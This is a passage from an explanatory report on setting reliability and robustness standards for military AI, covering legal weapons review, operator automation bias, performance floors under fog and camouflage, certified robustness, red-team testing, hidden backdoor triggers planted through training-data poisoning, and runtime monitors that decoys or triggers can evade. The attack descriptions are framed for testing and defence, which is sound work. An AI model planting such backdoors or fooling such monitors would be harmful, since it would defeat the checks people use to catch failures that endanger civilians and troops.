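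A score of 95% does not make a strike lawful either, because the commander may still have a feasible way to check further, or the strike may threaten too many bystanders. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will weaken if states treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". The cost rule can only help a commander choose among actions already judged lawful.

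### What a weapons review asks about reliability

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". The article sets no minimum reliability, and according to a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross, it does not specify how to carry out a review. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

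According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, legal reviewers must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in normal or expected use, which is difficult when an AI system is unreliable and opaque. If the drone aid could cue a weapon, a reviewer would need to know how often the aid mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in the places where the force plans to use it. The reviewer would also ask whether operators can direct the weapon at a specific military target and prevent those mistakes.

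Whether a system is reliable enough may depend on where and how it is used. An error rate that is tolerable on an empty stretch of sea could be unlawful in a town. In a 2024 article on reliability standards for autonomous weapons, Nathan Wood similarly accepts that unreliability affects how, when and where a force may use such weapons, but denies that it supports a blanket conclusion about them.

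Forces have used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there were no civilians and often with people supervising, according to the ICRC (2026). A good record in those conditions is weak evidence of how the weapons would perform on a road full of civilian vehicles. The ICRC sees a recent trend towards loosening these limits on use, so reviewers may have to judge weapons for settings where little evidence exists.

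Software that only recommends targets is a harder case for legal review because it may never control a weapon. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), draws on reviews of cyber weapons to suggest which AI tools need scrutiny and when a system that keeps learning needs another review. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) places legal review in the procurement phase, alongside assurance and the requirements for human-machine interaction. This timing gives lawyers a chance to influence the tests. Lawyers who arrive after testing has finished may find that the tests left out civilian objects such as trucks.

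### Four missions compared

The same error can be a nuisance in one mission and a catastrophe in another. The table separates the main consequences for four missions.

| Mission | False alarm | Miss | What the standard should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics: driverless trucks detecting obstacles | The convoy stops for a shadow | A truck hits a person | Collisions with people; delay per journey |
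| Defensive fire: stopping incoming missiles | The crew wastes an interceptor or shoots down a harmless aircraft | A missile hits the ship or base | Missiles missed; crewed aircraft labelled as missiles |
| Target nomination: listing targets for people to check | A strike may kill the wrong people | An enemy escapes, perhaps only for a time | Civilians on the list; errors that reviewers fail to catch |
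| Expendable drones: scouting ahead of crewed jets | A drone wastes its flight on a decoy | A pilot flies into an undetected threat | Cost per useful flight; separately, harm to people |

Soldiers travel with supply trucks, so logistics is not necessarily a safe choice for early fielding. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND researchers that a convoy of driverless trucks following a crewed one would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. If risk rises in proportion to time on the road, false stops and breakdowns that made journeys about 59% longer would cancel that benefit. A force should therefore test whole journeys as well as obstacle detection.

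A single fixed cut-off for defensive fire is a poor choice because air traffic changes. A cut-off that suits an empty sea during a missile attack becomes dangerous when an airline route reopens or friendly jets start to return. The standard should specify who may change the cut-off, and the crew's screen should show which one is in use.

Target nomination can use a low cut-off for listing a target and a much higher one for striking it, as long as people properly check the listed targets. The number they can check depends on staffing and time. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, needed only 20 people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If each check takes one person half an hour, 20 people can verify 480 targets in a 12-hour shift. With a list of 1,000, more than half would still be unchecked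 at the end of the shift, and staff would soon be tempted to shorten the checks.

The case for a low reliability threshold is strongest for expendable drones. The US Air Force's Skyborg programme envisaged drones flying ahead of crewed jets, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some to protect the pilots. Suppose a basic drone costs $2 million and breaks down and crashes on 5% of flights, while a better one costs $3 million and does so on 1%. Without enemy fire, losses average $100,000 per flight for the basic drone and $30,000 for the better one, so the basic drone is more expensive to use. If enemy fire also destroys a fifth of the drones that don't break down on each flight, the averages rise to $480,000 and $624,000, and the basic drone becomes the less expensive choice.

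That calculation covers only the loss of the drone. A cheap drone that crashes into a village or attacks a bus does as much harm as an expensive one. A pilot who relies on a drone for warning also needs it to detect threats, even if the force can easily replace it. For expendable systems, a standard should relax the limit on lost equipment and leave the limits on harm to people unchanged.

### How operators differ

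For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

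People with a little AI background, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on AI most. Their predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners that fades as they learn more.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the recommendations were right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to stick with their own answers. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on the 0-to-1 background scale, so the curve's fall at the high end is based on relatively few people. The researchers measured people's background but didn't change it, so the results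 can't show that a short AI course would make beginners more gullible.

Skill and difficulty also affected how often people switched their answers. People who had got every practice answer wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The best performers followed an "extensively tested" AI more often than one still in testing (20% against 16%), while the worst followed both at nearly the same rate. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. Real operators under pressure may likewise rely more on an aid when they are least able to check it.

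Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. About half of these rounds had wrong advice, so cadets followed it roughly 8% of the times they received it, and civilians 18%.

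The cadets' training may explain why their results differed from the civilians', but the study cannot confirm that. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, although the results still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were students rather than experienced operators.

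Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that training against overreliance may not reduce algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they seem to include rounds in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

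An operator's working conditions can matter as much as their background. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes live-fire trials in which 12 military police officers wore goggles that dimmed their sight and used rifles with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The goggles and the aid's reliability both affected how many friendly targets the officers shot, and the effect of one depended on the other. Neither had a measurable effect on missed threats, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. A reliability threshold that works in good visibility may therefore be inadequate in poor visibility, even for the same soldier using the same aid.

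Age and nationality may also affect how much people trust AI. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older ones, and 70% of respondents in China trusted it, compared with 25% in the United States. Senior commanders may always be warier of AI than their junior staff if age itself is the cause, but the gap will fade if the cause is generational. These differences don't show who would catch more of a machine's errors, because trust reported in a survey is a poor guide to behaviour.

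### The least experienced user or the certified pair

One way to allow for these differences is to set the machine's error limit for the least experienced operator authorised to use it. If experienced operators catch 80% of the machine's errors and new ones catch 40%, a permitted harmful error rate of 0.4% again limits the machine's own error rate to 2% with experienced operators and about 0.7% with new ones. Applying the stricter limit to everyone would let any authorised operator take over at short notice. But it would take about 450 flawless trials to demonstrate instead of about 150, and would rule out a machine with a 1% error rate that experienced operators could use safely.

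The least experienced users may not be the ones most at risk. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch to its answer. A veteran who has stopped checking may also perform worse than a nervous recruit. A force that chooses this policy should test several groups and set the threshold for whichever performs worst with the machine.

The alternative is to certify the system and its trained operators together. An approval would cover one version of the software, used by people who had completed a specific course and passed a test with it. Armed forces already do something similar with pilots, who must qualify on each type of aircraft. Wood supports the principle, arguing that critics are wrong to judge an autonomous weapon by the system's reliability alone. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls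 for training personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. Such a requirement is useful only if someone checks that the training worked.

Joint certification needs a sample of operators as well as a sample of targets. If 29 randomly chosen graduates of the course all pass, testers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of graduates would. Each new operator would still have to pass individually. Operators must be chosen at random because a programme office could otherwise get a mediocre machine approved by testing it with an elite crew. An ally that buys the system but trains its crews differently would need to repeat the operator tests.

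This approach is hardest to maintain in war, when trained crews are killed or exhausted and commanders put whoever is available at the console. The certificate provides no evidence of how those replacements will perform. A threshold set for the weakest group of operators would offer more protection if the testers had included people like the replacements.

The better policy depends on whether the force can control who uses the system. An air-defence battery has a fixed crew and can cause a catastrophe, so joint certification is worth the effort. A search aid that any infantry squad might pick up should meet the threshold for its weakest likely users. If a battery loses its certified crew, it could continue to display aircraft tracks but require approval from a certified officer elsewhere before it fires. A commander who cannot reach a certified officer during a missile attack may still use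 the uncertified crew, but should have to make that decision personally.

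## How can a standard cover changed environments and deliberate attack?

A standard can cover changes in weather, terrain and sensors by setting a minimum score for each condition. Deliberate attack is harder to cover, because an enemy looks for conditions in which a system fails and then creates them. Mathematical guarantees exist for very small changes to an image. For the larger changes an enemy is likely to make, the most practical requirement is that the system withstand attacks by a test team with a fixed budget.

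### Where the failures come from

The weather, terrain or sensor may differ from anything in a model's training data, which researchers call distribution shift. When drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, fog and light rain reportedly made the cameras much less effective (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*). Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the technology readiness scale that armed forces normally use can miss this problem. A prototype reaches level 7 of 9 by working in an operational environment, but a model that works in the desert may fail in the jungle.

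An enemy can also use nets, decoys or smoke to change what the system's sensors pick up, or jam the signals it depends on. If nets defeat the drone aid, the enemy may soon put them on every truck.

Other attacks exploit the way a model processes data. Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, explained in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a specially designed sticker could lead software to classify a tank as a school bus. Attackers can also corrupt the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns before anyone fields it. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) calls these attacks evasion and poisoning, respectively. According to the annex, no single defence covers every vulnerability, and defences may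 lower a model's ordinary performance.

### Why each condition needs its own minimum

Suppose the drone aid finds 96% of vehicles in clear air and 60% in dust. If a tenth of the vehicles in a test are in dust, it scores

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%.

On a mission where seven-tenths of the vehicles are in dust, it scores

0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.8%.

With a 90% threshold, the aid would pass the test but miss nearly three in ten vehicles on the mission, even though the software had not changed.

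An average can hide an even worse weakness. If a condition makes up a share w of the test and the threshold is T, a system that is perfect everywhere else can pass with a score in that condition as low as

(T − (1 − w)) / w.

If the threshold is 90% and a tenth of the test is in dust, an aid that found nothing in dust could pass by finding everything elsewhere. With a threshold of 95%, it could still pass with a score of 50% in dust.

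A minimum score for each condition, or floor, solves this problem because it does not depend on the mix of conditions. An aid that finds at least 80% of vehicles in every tested condition will average at least 80% on any mission in those conditions. An enemy who lays smoke can push performance down to the floor for smoke, but no lower if the test smoke was realistic. The example aid would fail an 80% floor for dust, so its developer would have to improve it or the force would have to exclude dust from its operating envelope.

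The floors can differ between conditions. A force might accept 65% in dust if unaided operators find only half the vehicles there. But separate floors make testing more expensive, because each condition needs its own sample. Four kinds of weather, three of terrain and three levels of light make 36 combinations. Testers will have to group some of them and will need evidence that the grouped conditions affect the system in the same way.

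### What recent tests of perception found

The closest public test to the drone aid's task comes from search and rescue. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors to find people in drone images, then added artificial smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other effects at three strengths. They used clear images to set the confidence score each detector needed to draw a box, and kept that setting throughout, as a crew in the field would have to.

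On one of the two image sets, rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had found in clear conditions. At the strongest darkness setting, which left less than a twentieth of the original light and represents dim dusk rather than night, the share of people they found fell to zero on both sets. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The boxes they still drew in poor conditions were mostly in the right place, so an operator would have seen fewer boxes but few obvious errors.

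Conditions that reduce image contrast by similar amounts can affect detection very differently. The heaviest smoke and dust settings lowered contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. A standard that defined its operating envelope by contrast alone would not distinguish between these conditions.

The strength of each condition also matters. Levy Birkental and colleagues tested two versions of software that spots drones from the ground in ten levels of artificial fog. One version was trained only on clear images, and the other on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The table shows each version's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects, draws fewer false boxes and places boxes more accurately.

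| Fog density setting | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 (lightest) | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.14 (heaviest) | 2.2 | 9.3 |

A test in only clear air and the heaviest fog would not show that the first version had already lost most of its score at 0.07. Levy Birkental and colleagues stress that the largest single drop comes with the lightest fog, but that step is five times as wide as the later ones, and the score falls fastest between 0.05 and 0.08. Either way, testers need to measure at several fog levels to find where performance collapses.

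Training on fog lowered the score in clear air by 5.2 points and raised it by 32 points at a fog setting of 0.09. If every flight were either clear or that foggy, the fog-trained version would have the higher average score when more than about one flight in seven was foggy. The gain may be smaller in real fog, because the researchers trained and tested this version on the same kind of artificial fog. In the search-and-rescue study, extra training on artificial darkness helped with stronger artificial darkness but not with real night images.

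In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage to 56.8 on vehicles with real camouflage. The researchers then used a generative AI model to add camouflage to some training images. They also tried a version of the model tuned on real examples, including multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide vehicles from several types of sensor.

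| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| A quarter with camouflage added by the general model | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Half with camouflage added by the tuned model | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The general model raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, even though the score for multi-spectral camouflage fell by 4.5 points. That fall is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. If a standard required a score of at least 70 for every type of camouflage, only the detector in the middle row would pass. A force that expected mainly multi-spectral camouflage might still prefer the detector in the last row.

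The test photographs were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see but hard to tell apart from similar types. Camouflage might reduce performance less for a drone aid that only has to find vehicles, or more because its targets are smaller.

### Stating the requirement

The simplest way to specify robustness is to set minimum performance levels for a defined range of conditions. For the drone aid, a standard might require it to find 85% of vehicles when visibility is above 5 km and 70% when it is between 2 and 5 km. Official guidance describes what to test but does not set such figures. The British training card *Measuring Robustness* tells developers to test rare cases and degraded inputs. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit, asks whether teams have tested for natural disturbances, attacks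 and poisoned data.

Floors suit conditions that testers can list and reproduce. To cover manipulation that nobody has thought of, a standard could instead require that the model's answer stay the same under any input change below a certain size. Testers cannot try every such change, so showing that a model meets this requirement takes a mathematical proof. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI recommends such formal methods as a supplement to physical tests.

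### What certified robustness guarantees

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes randomised smoothing, a way to obtain such a proof for a large image classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common result. A small change to the original image shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the results.

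Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

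If σ is 0.5 and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "truck" and 10% "bus", then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. For scale, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

The software can only estimate these probabilities, so the guarantee has a confidence level too. If 299 copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 99% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as a test with no failures. With σ at 0.5, R is then about 1.16. Using 2,995 copies would take ten times the computing and raise R only to about 1.55, even if they all agreed.

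On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave correct answers that were guaranteed to hold against changes up to size 0.5 for 49% of images, and up to size 3 for 12%. The stronger noise used for size 3 also lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. These figures date from 2019 and newer methods may do better, but a camouflage net that altered 1,000 pixels by 100 brightness levels would be a change of size 12.

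The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image, which would earn a certificate for all of them and be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then protects the wrong answer. These certificates usually do not cover rotating or shifting the image, or behaviour that someone has hidden in the model during training. Attackers who can see the certificates can also use them to guide their attacks. A standard that uses certification should therefore set a minimum share of answers that must be both correct and certified, and require the certificates to be kept secret.

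The drone aid adds a difficulty because it must find an unknown number of vehicles and draw a box around each. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a smoothing method that covers both the boxes and their labels, but notes that such methods are hard to use where speed is critical. Other researchers have developed guarantees against physical patches such as stickers. According to *MRCert* (2026), methods that detect a patch by hiding parts of the image cannot provide any guarantee once the system is in use.

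### Testing against a team with a budget

Without a proof that covers realistic attacks, a standard can specify how much attack effort a system must withstand. It might require the drone aid to still find 70% of vehicles in clear air after five specialists have spent four weeks and $50,000 trying to defeat it. The standard also has to state what the specialists know about the aid. They will probably find weaknesses faster with a copy of the model than by only watching the drone fly, and an enemy may get a copy by capturing a drone.

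DARPA's SABER programme is developing a team of this kind, which combines physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model itself. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that people have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, data links or surroundings. DARPA planned to test self-driving ground vehicles for nine months and then drones for another nine. The team would receive different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much access matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

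Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, measures the team's effectiveness as

1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C),

where P is the share of its normal performance that the system keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Performance means average speed for the ground vehicle and mission success for the drone.

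This index suits a programme that wants its attackers to improve, but it would make a poor pass mark. With equal weights, an attack that leaves a system with 90% of its performance, with time and cost both at 0.1, gets the same score as one that leaves it with only 10%, with both at 0.5. A commander would worry far more about the second attack. A standard can avoid this problem by fixing the time, cost and access in advance and then measuring performance.

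A pass would also need an expiry date, because an enemy can get better at attacking. Bastian's goal was for the team to become 40% more effective within each nine-month exercise. A pass shows only that one team failed to find a serious weakness within its budget, and a hostile state may have a much larger budget.

DARPA's earlier programme, GARD, aimed to replace defences that worked only against particular attacks with broader ones. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public outputs as a platform for repeatable tests, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images for studying physical patches, and training material. DARPA passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down in 2024. The tools help different test teams compare results, but they do not set how much resistance to attack is enough. DARPA's *SABER* still describes the operational security risks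 of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

### Hidden behaviour from training

A test team may also miss a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model and that appears only with a particular trigger. The drone aid might work normally but ignore any truck with a certain symbol on its roof. Even 299 flawless trials would not expose the backdoor if none included the symbol.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied such backdoors in its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find them. Analysts can look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works best on small models. They can also work backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger, which takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

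Backdoor defenses that worked for images often failed for language. No known method is certain to remove a backdoor while preserving the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

To protect against poisoning, a standard should therefore require developers to document where the data and the original model came from, and to have independent specialists scan the finished model. A performance threshold is not suited to this purpose. If the specialists find a backdoor, the safest response is to retrain from a trusted model and trusted data.

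### How a system can tell that it has left its envelope

Floors apply only inside the operating envelope, so the operator needs to know when the system has left it. Developers can add a monitor, software that checks for unfamiliar conditions while the system runs. It may measure the image itself, compare the model's internal response with its responses to training images, or track the model's confidence.

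Each method can fail. The contrast check suggested earlier for the drone aid would detect heavy dust, but the search-and-rescue results show that contrast is a poor guide to performance. A check set to react to dust would also react to smoke in which the aid still found some vehicles.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) offers some support for monitoring image degradation. When researchers added artificial damage to everyday photographs, all the detectors' scores generally fell steadily as the damage worsened. But damage that disrupted object shapes tended to lower scores more than damage that mainly made the picture look worse. A monitor that judged picture quality alone could therefore miss the more harmful changes.

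A detector's confidence scores can also be misleading. In the fog experiment, the detector trained on clear images stopped giving confident correct detections at moderate fog levels, which a monitor could have flagged. The version trained on fog still gave many detections with a confidence near 80% at every fog level, including the heaviest, where its overall score was very low. A monitor that checked only these detections might miss the failure, because it would have no information about the drones the detector had missed.

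Monitors are most promising for changes that visibly degrade the whole image. They are much weaker against a good decoy or a backdoor trigger, because the rest of the image may look normal.

### Setting the monitor's error rates

Before testing a monitor, testers have to decide when it should warn the operator. The sensible threshold is the point where the system's performance drops below the required minimum, which they can find by testing the system at several levels of fog or dust. The monitor is wrong if it fails to warn beyond that point or warns before it.

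The limits for both can come from what the human-machine team has to achieve. Suppose, as before, that the drone aid misses 4% of vehicles in clear air and 40% in dust. Operators rely on the aid unless the monitor warns them, and then they search the raw video themselves. When they search the raw video, they miss 20% of vehicles in clear air and 30% in dust.

If the team may miss at most 32% of vehicles in dust, the monitor's detection rate d must satisfy

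30% × d + 40% × (1 − d) ≤ 32%,

so it must detect at least 80% of dusty periods. If the team may miss at most 5% in clear air, the false-warning rate f must satisfy

4% × (1 − f) + 20% × f ≤ 5%,

so the monitor may give false warnings in at most about 6% of clear periods. The calculation assumes that operators do better than the aid in dust. If they did worse, switching to the raw video would increase the number of missed vehicles.

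A false-warning rate of 6% may still be too high where dust is rare, because false warnings can then outnumber correct ones, as they can with an air-defence aid's alerts. If one minute in 100 is dusty, only about 12% of the monitor's warnings would be correct, and developers would have to cut the false-warning rate to about 0.8% to make half of them correct. The standard should use whichever limit is stricter for the place where the force will fly.

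Testers should report both rates separately for dust, smoke, fog and darkness, because an average can hide the monitor's weaknesses as well as the aid's. They should also test conditions that the monitor's developers did not prepare for. An enemy may try to trigger the monitor, for instance by lighting smoky fires, so that operators abandon a working aid. The team that attacks the system should therefore get credit for every minute it makes the aid unusable, as well as for every truck it hides.

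## What must happen when the system fails?

When a military AI system fails, a person or another system must detect the failure quickly, and there must be a tolerable way to continue without the AI. Simple software can sometimes take over automatically, as it does in the F-16 fighter, where it has saved at least 13 pilots. Otherwise a person has to take over, and they may be slow to respond and out of practice.

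### Measuring resilience

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that measures how people and machines work together before, during and after a simulated disruption. Its committee considered such methods promising but found little guidance on how to design or test teams for conditions near the limits of an AI's abilities.

A standard can measure resilience by how long the system takes to detect a fault, how long it takes to warn the operator, how long the operator takes to respond, and how long normal service takes to resume. It also has to limit how much performance drops in the meantime.

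Which stages matter most depends on the fault. Suppose the drone aid passes over one vehicle a minute and a fault lasts ten minutes. In dust, operators miss 40% of vehicles if they rely on the aid and 30% if they search the raw video. When the software freezes in clear air, they miss every vehicle if they wait for the aid's boxes and 20% if they search the raw video. The table shows how many of the ten vehicles they would miss on average.

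| Fault | Operator switches to raw video after one minute | After five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Frozen software | 2.8 | 6.0 |

A faster warning hardly helps in dust, because the raw video is not much better than the aid. A second sensor would help more. After a freeze, however, most of the harm comes from the delay. Each type of fault therefore needs its own time limit.

Testers have to cause faults deliberately, because they cannot measure how long a system takes to detect a fault unless they know when it began. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends giving testers an interface for altering sensor readings and injecting software faults, though it warns that faults introduced this way may not be as complex as real failures. Testers should not rely on the average detection time, because one slow detection can distort it. If a system detects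 nine faults in one second each and the tenth in five minutes, the average is about 31 seconds.

### When communications are lost

A drone that loses contact with its operator may keep flying until it is out of range, unless someone has programmed a place for it to return to. The Department of Defense's guide to unmanned systems recommends that, after a set time without contact, the system move to a safe state chosen in advance and the controller's screen immediately show the loss. The system should also be able to tell an unexpected loss from a planned one.

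Orders sent just before the link fails are harder to handle. In one of the guide's examples, a drone is set to return to base if it loses contact, but has just received a command to fire. The guide suggests limiting how long an undelivered command remains valid. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes, so an old command to fire could direct a weapon at whatever has taken the truck's place. A command to return home could safely remain valid for the whole flight.

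An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If every drone flies home when it loses contact, one jammer can clear an area of drones. A reconnaissance drone could instead finish its route and bring the video back. An armed drone could do the same, but it should not start a new attack, since nobody could call it off.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance pairs a complex learned controller with a verified monitor and a verified fallback. It is useful because developers usually cannot prove that the controller will always behave safely, but may be able to prove that a much simpler program will stop it in time. The unmanned systems guide cites ASTM F3269-17, an existing drone standard that uses this approach.

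For a driverless supply truck, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers define a limit, such as never hitting an obstacle, and a fallback, such as braking in a straight line.
2. Many times a second, the monitor measures the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
3. The monitor calculates whether the truck could still stop if it waited until the next check to brake.
4. If it could not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller, applies the brakes and alerts the operator.
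5. The monitor returns control only once the road is clear by a comfortable margin.

The margin in the last step prevents rapid switching. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an indicator that turns green above 50% and red below it, so small fluctuations around 50% keep changing its colour. A truck without a margin could similarly lurch between braking and accelerating.

The distance the truck needs is

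stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which it slows. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 30 metres. If the delay is really two seconds, the truck covers all 30 metres before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at full speed. Testers therefore have to measure the delay on the real vehicle.

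According to the guidebook, run-time assurance works with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements and lets testers try riskier behaviour without risking a catastrophe. But it takes computing power, adds software that needs its own verification, and depends on a safety boundary that can be hard to define when many variables interact.

The method works well for limits on height, speed, distance or area, which a simple program can check. It works much less well for deciding whether a vehicle is a military truck or a bus, because the monitor would have to recognise vehicles at least as well as the model it was checking. Even the supply truck is only partly protected if the monitor relies on the learned model to find obstacles, because the monitor won't brake for a person the model has missed.

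### When there is no safe state

The unmanned systems guide treats a state as safe if its risk is acceptable for the task and surroundings, so armed weapons are unsafe during transport but can be safe when engaging a target. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. That might be acceptable in open water but not in a shipping lane, and the guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

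Some tasks have no safe state. If an air-defence classifier fails during a missile attack, holding fire leaves the unit exposed, while firing at everything could bring down friendly aircraft. A commander has to choose the less harmful fallback in advance, based on what is likely to be in the sky. One option is a simple rule to fire only at objects approaching faster than any friendly aircraft could. This would let slow drones and cruise missiles through and would still depend on accurate tracking.

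A better safeguard may be outside the system, such as a neighbouring battery with different software, or shelters for the troops. For tasks with no safe state, a standard should require this kind of backup before a unit may depend on the AI.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The best-documented military example of an automatic fallback is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It protects pilots who would otherwise fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

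Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how an automatic recovery system saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up when it was less than four seconds from impact.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order:

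1. Do no harm. It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must allow low flying, close formation and attacks on ground targets.
3. Avoid collisions.

Preventing crashes therefore comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. Skoog explains in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* that the system should act only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". The system checks its own data and calculations to avoid acting on errors.

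The second priority matters because pilots can switch the system off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. A more cautious version that could prevent all of them would prevent only about 90% if it annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for a tenth of their flying time.

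To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The system has to act within the resulting "nuisance budget", which is the time between the point where pilots would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last point where a recovery could still clear the ground.

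Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to how much time the pilot has left. Suppose an aircraft is 200 metres above the last height at which it could recover. The pilot has four seconds if the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, but less than one second if it is descending at 300.

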